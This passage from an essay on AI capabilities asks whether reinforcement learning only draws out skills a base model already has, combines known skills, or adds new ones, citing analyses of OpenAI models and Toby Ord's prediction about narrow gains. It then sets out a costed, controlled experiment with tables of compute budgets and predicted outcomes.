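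OpenAI's models may be a larger example. The analysts Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of improvement. They cite no statement or document from OpenAI to support this. Even if they are right, the models may not have begun reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI as feeding data from all its training programmes back into mid-training, which would have changed the starting point each time.

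The studies by Yue, Wu, Wen and their colleagues have the opposite weakness. They sampled both the base model and its trained version many times, but they used small models and training budgets far below Cursor's share of compute.

### Ord's prediction about breadth

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord predicts that as reinforcement learning grows, models will become very strong in the areas developers choose for training and improve much less elsewhere. This prediction can be tested on new models. If he is right, the link between subjects will be weaker than it was with GPT-3 and GPT-4, when a better score in one subject tended to come with better results in others. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically aimed at, so gains were broad, and users found abilities that the developers hadn't known about.

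The mathematics results fit the first half of the prediction, since mathematics is easy to check and developers train on it heavily. They also offer a hint about the second half, because many of the October manuscripts were apparently much better as proofs than as explanations. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof checker can reward an argument for being valid but not for being clear. However, OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, so it may not have asked for good writing. According to Infobae, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said the papers he had looked at did a better job of citing other authors.

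Mathematicians also value finding good questions, which the Erdős benchmark doesn't measure. Some experts think many of the October problems were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the experts are right, the model has a skill that is hard to score with a simple checker, which would count somewhat against Ord.

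Broad benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts about 71% of the time on GDPval, a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks from 44 occupations. But developers now buy training tasks in many of the same fields. More than 35 companies sell such tasks, and OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, for agents to practise on. A model could therefore improve in all 44 occupations because skills transferred between them or because its developer trained it on each one.

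A fair test of Ord's prediction needs a list of the trained subjects and a comparison with pretraining. Suppose more reinforcement learning raises scores by 30 points on trained subjects and by 3 points on others, a ratio of 0.1. If more pretraining raises scores by 10 points on the same trained subjects and by 8 on the others, a ratio of 0.8, then Ord is right. Similar ratios would show he is wrong, even if both were low. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, GRPO training on one science raised scores in other subjects only slightly. This fits the prediction, but the experiments included no pretraining run for comparison.

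### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling the whole history of one model. They could pretrain a model with 10 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens of searchable text, all written before reasoning models appeared so that it contains none of their solutions. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. They would then start every run from the same checkpoint and test each one at three reinforcement-learning budgets. The last column assumes episodes of 10,000 tokens.

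| Compute relative to pretraining | FLOP | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 × 10²⁰ | 750,000 |
| 10% | 6 × 10²¹ | 7.5 million |
| 100% | 6 × 10²² | 75 million |

A decisive test would compare three groups of training runs with equal compute. The first would receive only right-or-wrong rewards. The second would practise the same tasks with error messages, partial credit and scores for each step, and any compute used for judging would count towards its total. This group couldn't learn from a stronger model, because that would bring in outside skills. The third would continue ordinary pretraining, to show what the same compute achieves without reinforcement learning. Each group would need at least three runs with different random seeds, since results in earlier experiments varied a lot between seeds. A short run with random rewards would also show how much of the gain occurs without information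 about correctness.

The test problems come in three sets of 200. The base model already sometimes solves problems in the first set. Each problem in the second set needs several steps that the base model can perform separately but that never occur together in its training text. Each problem in the third set needs at least one step that the base model can't perform even in isolation, such as applying the winning strategy for an invented game. Answers should be programs or proofs, which are hard to guess, and the researchers should sort correct solutions by method.

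To check that a skill is absent, the researchers search the pretraining text and then give the base model 16,384 attempts at each problem. They try several prompts, show it the answer format and don't exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. If every attempt at the 200 problems in a set fails, about 3.3 million in total, the model's average pass rate on that set is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. For the third set, the model also has to fail at the missing step when tested on that step alone.

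The researchers should give all models the same tools and the same maximum length per attempt, then compare them at equal numbers of attempts and again at equal numbers of tokens. If the trained model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and the base model 1,000, the second comparison gives the base model ten times as many attempts. The researchers should also test all models on tasks left out of training, including some that share steps with the training tasks and some from unrelated subjects.

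The three explanations predict different results.

| Measurement | Elicitation | Combination of known skills | Acquisition of a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the base model does with 16,384 attempts | Solves nearly everything the trained model solves | Performs each step but fails at the whole task | Also fails at one of the steps on its own |
| Trained model's lead as attempts increase | Disappears | Remains on combined tasks only | Remains on the missing step too |
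| Effect of more outcome-only training | Gains stop once the model reliably solves what it could already solve | The model solves longer and longer combinations | The missing step appears and spreads |
| Effect of removing easier practice tasks | Small | Large, because long combinations rarely succeed by chance | Large, and training may never start |
| Effect of richer feedback at equal compute | Faster learning, same problems solved | Earlier first successes | Possibly the difference between learning the step and never finding it |
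| Transfer | To tasks that reward the same habits | To new combinations of the same steps | To any task that needs the new step |

The first two rows follow almost directly from the definitions, so they are better supported than the predictions about richer feedback and easier practice tasks. Those predictions are based on the small experiments with string functions, invented puzzles and artificial grammars, and a larger model might behave differently.

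Comparing the groups would also show whether the reward is the bottleneck. Suppose the model with richer feedback learns the second set of problems at the 1% budget, and the model with outcome rewards learns it at 100%. Then more compute made up for the sparse signal, but it took up to 100 times as much. If only the model with richer feedback learns the third set, 75 million episodes weren't enough to replace the missing information. If neither model learns it, a lack of suitable attempts or tasks is a more likely cause than the number of bits in the reward.

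Such an experiment is affordable. At $2 per GPU-hour and the hardware efficiencies assumed earlier, the nine main runs and the original pretraining would cost about $2.6 million. The smaller budgets need no separate runs because they can be checkpoints on the way to the largest. Giving the base model and the nine final models 16,384 attempts at every problem would add about $110,000. The researchers would also need about 4.7 million practice tasks if they used each task once, with 16 attempts, which is feasible only for tasks that a program can generate.

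A result for a 10-billion-parameter model might not hold for a model as large as Astra, which can draw on far more component skills. Episodes of a million tokens would also cost 100 times as much each. Frontier developers could provide some of the missing evidence without training anything new. They could keep the checkpoint from which each reinforcement-learning run began, give it thousands of attempts at problems short enough to make that affordable, and publish the results beside those of the finished model.
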